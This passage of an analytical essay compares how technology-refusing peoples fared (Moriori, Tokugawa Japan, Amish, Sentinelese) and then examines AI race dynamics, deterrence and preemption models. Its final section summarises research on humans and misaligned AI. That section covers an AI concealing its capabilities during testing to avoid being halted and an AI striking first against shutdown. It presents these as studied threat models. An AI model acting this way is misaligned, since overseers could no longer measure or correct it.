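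Britain could have protected them. Its representative in New Zealand warned in 1836 that the invasion would probably end in their "extermination or enslavement", but the authorities in New South Wales did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, sent no official there until 1855 and let slavery continue until 1863. In 1870 a court gave more than 97 per cent of the land to Māori because they had conquered it before 1840, although most of them had already left. The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* (2021) records the government's apology. About 2,000 people are now registered with the trust that represents the Moriori.

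### Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. Armies used thousands of them in the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa family to power around 1600. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that Japan then turned away from a weapon it had mastered. From 1607 the Tokugawa government took control of gunsmiths and decided which orders they could fill. It ordered fewer and fewer guns itself, and the sword became the main weapon again.

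Perrin thought the samurai, Japan's warrior class, disliked guns because a farmer could use one to kill a swordsman. Swords were also a mark of rank, and Japan was hard enough to invade that it could do without guns. Perrin wrote during the nuclear arms race and wanted to show that a society could give up one weapon and still progress in other areas.

Historians object that Japan never gave up the gun. The shogunate and the regional lords kept arsenals, samurai continued to study gunnery, and both sides used guns in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. David Howell's 2009 article, *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, describes guns as common in villages, where farmers used them to hunt and to protect crops from animals. Demand for military guns would also have fallen without any policy restricting them, because Japan had almost no wars for the next two centuries.

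A weaker version of Perrin's argument survives these objections. The shogunate did restrict guns, and Japanese gun design changed little, so most of the country's guns in 1850 were still matchlocks, which Western armies had abandoned long before. But the shogunate had already defeated its rivals at home and faced no dangerous enemy nearby, so its example doesn't show that a country under threat could safely do the same.

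Japan also used force against foreigners. In the 1630s the shogunate expelled the Portuguese and confined European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. When Portuguese envoys came in 1640 to ask for trade to resume, the shogunate executed 61 of the party. Portugal could not punish a country with such large armies. In 1825 the shogunate ordered its coastal forces to fire on Western ships, but it withdrew the order in 1842 after learning how badly Britain was beating China in the First Opium War.

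In July 1853 US Commodore Matthew Perry sailed four warships, two of them steamers, into the bay below the shogun's capital, Edo, now Tokyo, and refused to go to Nagasaki instead. He delivered a letter from the American president asking for trade, coal for ships and good treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and said he would return for the answer with a larger force. He came back in February 1854 with about twice as many ships. Neither side had fired a shot in battle when the shogunate signed a treaty in March that opened two ports to American ships.

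This was successful compellence, and more demands followed. In 1858 Japan signed treaties with five Western powers that opened more ports to trade, limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. In Sechser's account, weak states refuse threats because they fear further demands like these, but Japan had just seen what happened when China fought.

Japan used the time it had gained to build up its military. The shogunate lifted its ban on building large ships in 1853 and opened a naval school with Dutch instructors in 1855. Western warships shelled two of the most powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, in 1863 and 1864. Both then bought Western rifles and ships, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate. In 1876 Japan sent warships to Korea and obtained an unequal treaty much like the ones Western powers had imposed on Japan.

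Japan could catch up this quickly because it already had skilled metalworkers, governments that could collect taxes and scholars who read Dutch books on gunnery. It also had time to change its mind because in Japan, as in China, the Western powers wanted ports rather than territory.

### The Amish

The Amish are a Christian group who refuse military service and are best known for driving horse-drawn buggies. They split from the Swiss Mennonites in the 1690s. Persecution in Europe was one reason they moved to America (Wang, 2009).

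Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as adults. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years, but at last year's growth rate of roughly 2.5 per cent, doubling would take about 28 years.

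The 3,285 Amish congregations, each of 20 to 40 households, make their own rules about technology. On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly describes the Amish as "surprisingly pro technology". Ems, who reports on three years of research among them in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, found that Amish leaders care little about how a device works and a great deal about how it would affect the community.

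One settlement sends out about 100 construction crews a day, and the crews needed to make calls from the road. Some ministers worried that mobile phones would bring pornography and secret text messages, so the settlement adopted a "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the mobile network and runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A crew can share it, but it is awkward to carry and can't send texts or open a web page. Even so, Ems often met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it.

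The Amish also depend on the economy around them. For *This Amish company embraced robots*, German (2025) visited Flextur, an Amish-owned factory in Ohio with 55 employees and $12.6 million in annual sales. For decades it was the largest American maker of horse-drawn farm machinery. It gave up that business in 2023 and now makes parts and equipment for outside customers, including aerospace and oil companies. One of its workers farms 40 acres at home without mechanised equipment, then drives his buggy to the factory and runs a $170,000 computer-controlled lathe. Amish families are growing and suburbs are replacing farmland, so fewer of them can live by farming alone.

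The Amish also need permission to live as they do. Wisconsin prosecuted three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish, for keeping their children out of school after the eighth grade. Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* explains that the Supreme Court's 1972 decision exempted the young people of an entire religion from a general law. But the Court decided the case by weighing the state's interests against the harm to the Amish, and the Pew Research Center points out that this approach didn't guarantee exemptions in later cases. Between 1972 and 1990 the Court upheld only three other claims for religious exemptions, all about unemployment pay.

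The Amish support their own elderly and object to Social Security, the federal pension system. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from the tax, but according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Amish and Mennonites*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in United States v. Lee (1982) that the exemption did not cover employers. The case involved an Amish farmer and carpenter who employed other Amish. In 1988, Congress extended the exemption to Amish employers with Amish workers. The Amish rarely seek public office and usually vote in small numbers, but their national committee negotiates with legislators about such conflicts, which Elizabethtown College says have also involved military service, child labour and photo identification.

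Some Amish have started to use AI. *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), German's later report for New York Magazine, describes Daniel Wengerd, a father in Holmes County, Ohio, who used ChatGPT to write his wife a Valentine's note. Wengerd is Flextur's chief executive and a minister in a church that bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones and filtered internet access. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes a young man who needed to research an excavating machine and had no computer at hand, so he called ChatGPT's phone number from his flip phone. Other Amish people use AI to improve emails to clients, review contracts and track production.

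These users are a small minority. Marcus Yoder, of a local Amish and Mennonite heritage centre, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI. If he is right, under 5 per cent of the settlement's about 40,000 people have tried it, or fewer than 2,000.

### The Sentinelese and the Great Andamanese

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel, a forested island of about 60 square kilometres in India's Andaman Islands. They hunt, fish and gather, and make arrowheads from the iron of wrecked ships. Outsiders don't know their language or how many of them there are, though most estimates are between 50 and 200.

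The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation of 1956 protects the islanders by letting the local administration reserve land for a tribe and forbid outsiders to enter without a pass. The administration has reserved all of North Sentinel and closed the sea within five kilometres of it. Indian anthropologists used to visit with coconuts and other gifts, and in 1991 some islanders took coconuts from their hands. The government ended these visits in the 1990s, partly because an ordinary infection could kill much of the population. It now watches the island from boats and aircraft.

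The Sentinelese defend the island themselves. They shot arrows at a helicopter that came to check on them after the 2004 tsunami, killed two fishermen whose boat drifted ashore in 2006, and killed John Chau, an American missionary, in 2018. India did not prosecute or punish them for any of this, and the police gave up trying to recover Chau's body. In 2025 the police arrested another American who had landed and left a coconut and a can of cola on the beach.

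The Great Andamanese, on the larger islands nearby, had bows and lived in a similar way. In 1858 Britain built a prison colony at Port Blair, on land they used. The Andamanese attacked it the next year, and the British drove them off with guns. The British later fed and housed many of them in a so-called Andaman Home, where diseases spread easily. Syphilis, measles and influenza killed far more of them than British guns did. There were about 5,000 Great Andamanese in 1858, by a common estimate. Censuses counted 625 in 1901 and 19 in 1961. About 50 people of Great Andamanese descent are alive today.

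North Sentinel could easily have gone the same way. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, landed with an armed party and took an elderly couple and four children to Port Blair. All six fell ill and the couple died, and Portman then sent the children home with presents. No British law kept settlers off the island. The Sentinelese survived the colonial period mainly because nobody wanted their island, which was small, surrounded by reefs and without a harbour. A government chose to protect them only later.

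### Four conditions for being left alone

Four things seem to affect whether a stronger group leaves alone one that lacks or refuses weapons and machines: how much others want what the weaker group has, how hard that would be to take, whether the weaker group has a stronger protector, and what the stronger group considers acceptable.

| People | What others wanted | Cost of taking it | Stronger protector | Norms of the strong | Result |
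|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moriori, 1835 | Land, then labour | Very low | Britain, which failed to act | Invaders' custom accepted conquest and slavery | Nearly all died |
| Japan, 1640–1840 | Trade | Very high | None | Europeans accepted conquest | Mostly left alone |
| Japan, 1853–54 | Ports and coal | Low for a limited demand | None | Western powers accepted naval threats | Opened ports, kept its government |
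| Great Andamanese, from 1858 | Land for a prison colony | Low | None | Britain accepted colonial settlement | Nearly all died |
| Amish in the United States | Farmland, at market prices | Low by force, but illegal | American courts and police | Religious freedom and property rights | Fast growth |
| Sentinelese today | Very little | Low for India | India | Indian law forbids contact | Left alone |

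Six rows are too few to measure how much each condition matters, and the conditions affect each other. For example, a protector usually has to be strong, and its willingness to help depends on its norms. Britain was a potential protector of the Moriori and was abolishing slavery in most of its colonies when the invasion began. But its stated norms did not help the Moriori for almost thirty years, because hardly anyone was there to enforce those norms.

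The difficulty of overpowering non-adopters matters less for those who are safe today. India could occupy North Sentinel in a day, and the United States could close every Amish school. The Sentinelese and the Amish each depend on the restraint of the government that is the strongest power they face. If it changed its mind, they could appeal only to its own courts and voters. Japan before the age of steam was in a better position because it could rely on distance and its own army, whatever Europeans thought of it.

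India also gives up almost nothing by leaving the Sentinelese alone. Its restraint faces a harder test on Great Nicobar, farther south, where a few hundred people called the Shompen live in the forest, most of them with little outside contact. The same regulation protects them, but their island lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes. In 2022 the Indian government approved a port, an airport, a power plant and a new town on the island. It says the project won't displace the Shompen, while critics warn that the settlers' diseases and the loss of forest could destroy them.

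### Are refusers safe because they are harmless?

Peoples who refuse powerful technologies can be conquered even if they threaten nobody, although the survival of the Amish might suggest otherwise. The clearest evidence is the Moriori, who were peaceful and offered their invaders food, medical care and a share of the land, but were still killed or enslaved. The Sentinelese, by contrast, have killed several visitors and still live on their island.

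A group that can't attack its neighbours gives them no reason to fear it, which removes one motive for war. But if a group won't defend itself, its land is easier to take. The Amish don't resist attack and own a lot of good farmland, but anyone who tried to seize it would face the police. The Moriori also refused to fight, but they had no police to protect them. The Sentinelese can't harm India, but they can harm a landing party, which discourages poachers and missionaries but would hardly slow an army.

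Harmlessness may still help a group indirectly by winning sympathy from a protector, but only if a protector exists and is paying attention. In Yoder, the Court gave weight to how law-abiding and self-sufficient the Amish were. American judges might have been less willing to exempt them from the school laws if their communities had been violent or had needed public support.

People also tend to learn about refusal from the groups that survived it. Suppose that 100 communities refuse modern weapons, 80 of them peaceful and 20 willing to fight, and that a tenth of each kind survive. That leaves eight peaceful communities and two willing to fight. Someone who studied only these ten might conclude that being peaceful had protected them, even though both kinds were equally likely to survive.

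Comparing similar groups with different fates helps to correct this. The Great Andamanese and the Sentinelese had much the same technology, so technology can't explain why only the Great Andamanese collapsed. The Amish who stayed in Europe held the same beliefs as those who left, yet their last separate congregation there merged with a Mennonite one in 1937. The European Amish disappeared mostly by emigrating and joining other churches. Their end was far gentler than that of the Moriori, but a count of only living communities would miss both groups.

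Refusers who later adopt the technology also drop out of the count. The figure of 421,200 Amish excludes the Beachy Amish, who drive cars, and most people who grew up Amish but didn't join the church. Japan stopped being an example of refusal within about fifteen years of Perry's arrival. If the communities under the most pressure are the most likely to adopt, those still refusing will mostly be the ones that faced the least pressure.

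## Arguments about one state gaining a decisive lead in AI

Even the strongest states in the historical cases had rivals, and weaker peoples could sometimes use those rivals, as Ethiopia did when it bought French rifles. Some writers expect that the first state to build very powerful AI could become stronger than all its rivals combined. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody outside the state could restrain it.

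Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that its military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says that a state with a monopoly on such AI "could reshape world affairs on its own terms". Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States should develop superintelligence first, while Hendrycks and his coauthors would rather have states deter each other from trying.

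The argument is that once AI can do AI research, a small lead turns into a large one, because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. This feedback is often called an intelligence explosion. The leading state would then use its AI to design weapons, break into enemy computers and expand its economy faster than anyone else could respond.

No state has ever had a decisive lead in AI, so most of the argument rests on forecasts, formal models and analogies with nuclear weapons or earlier technologies. Direct evidence exists for only parts of the argument, such as how well AI companies protect their models and how long submarines take to build.

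### Why being first might not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first state to reach some level of AI would dominate the rest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. A state with very advanced AI might well overwhelm one that had only today's AI, but a lead of one level may not be enough. To dominate, the leader might, for example, have to reach level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15.

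Whether a lead grows that large depends on the speed of progress. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If AI becomes ten times as capable every year, the leader's AI is about three times as capable as the rival's. If it becomes ten times as capable every month, the leader's AI is a million times as capable. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect an intelligence explosion worry about short leads.

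Rivals can also catch up by stealing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies were thought to have reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 means a company can keep out the most capable states. Such theft has happened before, when spies passed key information to the Soviet Union from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A rival may also train its own model on answers from the leader's model, a method called distillation.

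This is some of the best evidence against a lasting lead, because it concerns real security weaknesses and espionage. But a stolen model lacks the leader's later improvements, and the thief needs enough chips and skill to use and improve it. In a fast intelligence explosion, a copy a few months old might be of little use. The leader could also use its AI to improve its security, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge.

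They also argue that very fast progress would make people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage. That is a good reason not to race, but the states that had fallen behind would be no safer.

### New weapons and cyber operations

A leading state might use its AI to design weapons that no other state has. The strongest objection is that the state would still have to build them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue from the history of technologies such as electricity that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast AI could produce them. This argument by analogy would weaken if robots could build factories and more robots.

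Slow production delays a rival's new weapons, but it can also hurt the defender. The United States began building its first Columbia-class nuclear missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that if AI found a weakness in such a system, its owner might be unable to modify it in time.

Cyber operations need much less hardware. In principle, a leader could disable a rival's communications, power supply and missile controls before the rival knew it was under attack. But AI can also find and fix the flaws an attacker would use, and nobody knows whether attack or defence will gain more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities. Much of that record predates AI that could do such work by itself, so it is a weak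 guide to the future.

Cyber weapons could also increase the danger of war without making anyone dominant. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. AI could worsen this problem of private information because governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles.

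### Defeating nuclear deterrence

A nuclear state deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive to destroy something the attacker cannot bear to lose. To overcome this deterrent, a state leading in AI would have to find its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down whatever they fired, or disable the rival's whole command system.

To avoid nuclear retaliation, the leading state would have to stop almost all of a rival's warheads. Suppose the rival has 200 hidden warheads, and the leader can destroy 95 per cent of them before launch and intercept 90 per cent of the rest. On average one warhead still gets through, and the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, the leader could let through only about one warhead in 1,900. The calculation assumes each warhead survives or fails independently. An attack that disabled the command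 system could stop them all at once, which is why command systems matter so much in these arguments.

Fearon, one of the sceptics, wrote a chapter on nuclear deterrence in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). As Rendall and colleagues summarise it, he argues that states could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A weaker state can build decoys, move its launchers more often or add more of them. AI may help it to hide as well as its enemy to search. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette et al. (2026) recommend, among other things, that American forces use AI for deception.

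Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to nuclear forces might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is an equally good reason to doubt both confident predictions of safety and Aschenbrenner's confident prediction of dominance.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949 and, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), it kept an advantage in numbers and capability through the 1950s. Much of that advantage had disappeared by the early 1960s. Even while the United States had the only bombs, it could not make the Soviet Union give up control of eastern Europe, so a lead in the most destructive weapon need not be decisive. However, early atomic bombs were few, and they could not design better bombs or run an economy, as advanced AI might, so the analogy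 does not rule out a decisive lead in AI.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A state that led in AI might not need to attack anyone to dominate other states. If AI made its economy grow much faster than all the others, that state could eventually own most of the world's wealth. The table shows what would happen if the leading state started with a quarter of world output and its economy grew by 30 per cent a year. The growth rates are assumptions, not forecasts.

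| Growth in the rest of the world | Leader's share after 10 years | Leader's share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 77% | 97% |
| 20% a year | 43% | 62% |
| 3% for three years, then 30% | 40% | 40% |

In the first row, the rest of the world is 81 per cent richer after 20 years and nobody has attacked it, but it produces only 3 per cent of total output. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment. Economic growth might eventually help the leader overcome nuclear deterrence too, by paying for missile defences and the means to find submarines.

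In the last row, the rest of the world gets the same technology three years late and the leader's share stops at 40 per cent. The spread of technology is therefore the strongest objection to outgrowth. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that gradual gains from AI would spread across borders before anyone could pull far ahead. They add that rivals would foresee losing and could steal the technology or attack first.

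Rivals seem more likely to steal from the leader than to attack it. The leader would appear to be getting rich rather than preparing for war, and its rivals might be benefiting from its trade and inventions. There might never be a year when they preferred nuclear war to falling behind for another year.

The growth forecasts are uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow AI down. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas take time to move through purchasing, production and daily use. Neither side can test its view directly, because no economy has yet had AI that could replace most workers.

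### Would rivals attack first?

A state that expects to become helpless may prefer to fight while it still can. Katzke and Futerman use this logic to argue against the United States racing to build superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would have good reason to attack the American project before it was finished.

They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to either. The United States might hide its project, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or rivals might hold back from attacking because they thought they could win the race, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Keeping spies out also creates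 a problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the technology may see an attack as their only chance.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict. The players faced no real losses, so the game is only weak evidence of how governments would act. Their main argument shows that racing is dangerous if a decisive advantage is possible and everyone knows it, but it doesn't show that either condition holds.

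*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear model, a first strike pays only if the gain from success is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the up-front cost, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and D is the damage from retaliation. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If π is 0.5, the gain must be above 102. If π is 0.99, a gain of just over 2 is enough. Fear of retaliation therefore deters an attack as long as the attacker might fail.

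*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that an AGI race has no such restraint, because the loser could not strike back. This assumes that the first state with AGI dominates the second in every domain. If the second state still had submarines at sea, it could strike back, and the nuclear formula would still apply.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash from the RAND research institute, sets out the factors that could push a state towards a preventive attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

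The lagging state may therefore have more to fear from the leader than the reverse. This would fit Schub's finding that very unequal pairs of states are more prone to preventive conflict. But the RAND findings are judgements based on a framework, since there have been no wars over AGI to study.

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that rivals would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might not destroy the AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power for running computers. The strongest reasons to expect an attack are that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that governments might do so again if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced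 chips and was a possible cause of war long before the AI race began.

An attack would have to hit the right places at the right time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious time to attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants had to judge whether the technical claims about China's AI programme, and an American company's claim to have built AGI, were true.

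States can bomb data centres. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and neither host country had nuclear weapons.

These difficulties also affect the deterrence that Hendrycks and his coauthors propose, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, covertly at first and with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow AI down for a while. It could not stop people from finding more efficient algorithms, which might eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary. If projects also became hard to sabotage, only missiles would be left, and a mistaken belief about what one building contained could start a nuclear war.

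Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual capabilities. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND study, points out that teaching governments how powerful AI could become might make them more willing to attack. Keeping them ignorant would leave them unprepared, so their advisers face a hard trade-off.

### Models of racing and pausing

A state that doesn't attack must still decide whether to race. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is greater than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that threshold would rise to one in two.

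Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use less optimistic payoffs. After allowing for the dangers of a race and doubts about a decisive advantage, they give each state 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 3, and the other gets 0. Racing is then never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival might race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claims that one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race, and that cooperation brings extra benefits. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cooperation could become possible once his model includes catastrophic risks such as misuse and misaligned AI.

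None of these examples shows how the size of the gap affects the choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May, include it. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and four quantities determine which is better:

- The capability gap is 0 when the states are equal and grows with the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
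- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is the harm that both states suffer if the winner loses control, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how far the capability gap decides the winner. A small σ means that even a small gap nearly settles the race.

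A state that races moves faster but has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers' opinions, not on any record of accidents. If both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)).

If W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the loser gets nothing and the gap matters a great deal. With a gap of 0.3, the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning if both sides pause. Racing against a pausing laggard would raise this to 99 per cent, which isn't worth a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the leader pauses. The laggard then has a 5 per cent chance of winning if it also pauses and an 18 per cent chance if it races. It races unless C is above about 3.9, meaning it considers a catastrophe nearly four times as bad as a safe win is good.

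The formulas give these results for other gaps:

| Gap | Leader's chance if both do the same | What the states do as C rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both race below 1.6; from 1.6 to 8.9 each does what it expects the other to do; both pause above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Both race below 2.8; from 2.8 to 4.3 each does what it expects the other to do; both pause above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Both race below 1.4; only the leader pauses from 1.4 to 3.6; both pause above 3.6 |
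| 0.3 | 95% | Only the leader pauses below 3.9; both pause above 3.9 |

A small gap is therefore more likely than equality to make a race unavoidable, because the laggard has more to gain by taking risks and the leader is not yet safe enough to ignore the laggard. A wide gap removes the leader's reason to race but not the laggard's. If the loser kept some of the benefits, the laggard would be more cautious. With W at 0.7 and a gap of 0.3, the laggard would pause once C exceeded about 2.5.

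Roussel and colleagues present this as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence, but in their formulas, pausing in effect means developing it as safely as possible. Even when both states pause, their chances of winning add up to 1, so one of them always builds superintelligence. At a gap of 0.3, a laggard that pauses accepts a 95 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. The model also leaves out war, sabotage and bargaining, so it can show when a gap would discourage reckless development, but not whether the weaker state would then be secure.

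### Can a leader promise restraint?

A leading state might prevent a war by convincing its rivals that it would not use its advantage to destroy their independence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could do this. The paper does not assume that a decisive advantage is possible, since rivals might attack merely because they feared one.

They identify two main difficulties. A penalty that matters to the United States today may matter little once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. And even if its present leaders are sincere, later ones may not be, or the same people may change once they have that much power.

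A country that breaks a public promise damages its reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive leader only if the loss from breaking the promise is at least as great as the gain from domination. If the leader would gain 100 from domination and lose 20 from a ruined reputation, it will break the promise.

Spending money to show good intentions works even less well. The money is gone whatever the leading state does later, so spending it gives that state no reason to keep its word. An aggressive leading state would gladly spend it, because it has more to gain than a peaceful one from not being attacked before it is ready.

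The United States could soon begin to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. The details would matter. For example, a 2014 bill on war powers defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, which might not cover a quick attack by AI-designed weapons. More importantly, the United States could reverse all these measures, so they might slow a president who wanted to dominate other countries but would not stop a government united behind the idea.

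Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative methods that would be harder to undo:

- In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable, which the leader loses if it attacks.
- An active shield is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack.
- Automatic degradation disables the leader's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres, if it strikes first.

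An escrow deposit could soon become too small to matter. If the United States deposited a tenth of its yearly output and its economy then grew by 30 per cent a year, the deposit would be worth under 1 per cent of yearly output after ten years. The United States might do better to keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, since that country could destroy them if the United States attacked someone. To attack without losing the chips, the United States would have to defeat the host country at the same time as its main target, which an extremely capable leading state might be able to do.

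Active shields would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, and rivals would have to be sure there were no secret weapons without the same limits. The shields would also have to be hard to trick into detecting an attack that hadn't happened. AI adds a further problem to all such schemes, because a system that obeys the limits might help build a successor that doesn't, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

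Reassuring rivals is easier while they are still uncertain whether the United States will gain a decisive lead. Suppose a rival would lose 30 by attacking now and 100 if the United States later dominated it. It should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 per cent. If it sees a 40 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive lead, and a 90 per cent chance that it would abuse that lead, the chance of domination is 36 per cent, so the rival should attack. If modest measures reduce the chance of abuse to 60 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 24 per cent and the rival waits. Patell and Guest also point out that a promise not to abuse the lead may only have to last until the rival catches up.

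In this example, the measures prevent a war but do little to protect the rival if the United States gains a decisive lead. There would still be a 60 per cent chance that the United States abused its lead, and by then the rival could not stop it.

At that point, only a limit that the leader can't remove would still constrain it, such as a rival's surviving missiles or chips that another country can destroy. But a leader under such a limit can't get its way against everyone, so its lead isn't decisive. Patell and Guest raise a similar problem of definition when they ask whether a state that verifiably gives up the dangerous uses of its AI has shown restraint or never gained the advantage. A weaker state may be safer preserving some means of resistance than relying on a promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly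 recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead.

Patell and Guest's idea of restraint also covers only threats to a country's survival. The leading state could keep a promise not to threaten its rivals' survival while its economy grew to 97 per cent of world output. Its rivals would keep their borders and governments but would have very little influence over anything the leading state cared about.

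## Arguments about humans and far more capable AI

The stronger party could be a state with a decisive lead in AI, which people would still run, or the AI systems themselves, if they pursued goals that nobody meant them to have. Researchers call such systems misaligned, and use "alignment" for how closely an AI's goals match what people want. Several writers have applied the theory of war and bargaining to humans and misaligned AI. Some ask whether the two sides would fight, and others ask what humans would have left if there were no fight.

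### Why humans and AI might fail to agree

In the basic bargaining model, two sides settle if they agree about who is stronger and can trust each other's promises. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that humans and AI are unusually likely to meet neither condition.

The first problem is private information. As in Fearon's $100 game, no split can satisfy both sides if each is too confident of winning. Goldstein gives many reasons to expect humans and AI to disagree about their chances. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and nobody can fully explain how a trained AI reaches its decisions. There has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to an AI, while attacks on computer networks might matter more than territory. Humans may also be overconfident. If leaders think of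 AI as a docile tool, they may assume they are certain to win and see no reason to bargain.

Testing an AI may not reveal how capable it is. Mohseni models humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If the AI gains from continuing to operate, and can hide its ability with little loss and little chance of detection, every highly capable AI does so, including the aligned ones. Humans then learn little about the AI's strength, and can't treat concealment as a sign of bad intentions. Researchers have already got language models to underperform on purpose in capability tests, but this doesn't show that models would do so to avoid being halted.

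Hidden strengths matter less between states when the capability gap is very wide, but with AI, humans might not know the gap exists. They might threaten a system they thought was weak, or refuse it a concession, when it was already much stronger than they were.

The second problem is commitment. AI has become more capable as companies have used more data and computing power, and it may also improve in sudden jumps or by speeding up its own development. Humans would then be the declining side, with a reason to shut the AI down while they could. The AI could foresee this and act first. The same problem can lead a declining state to start a preventive war.

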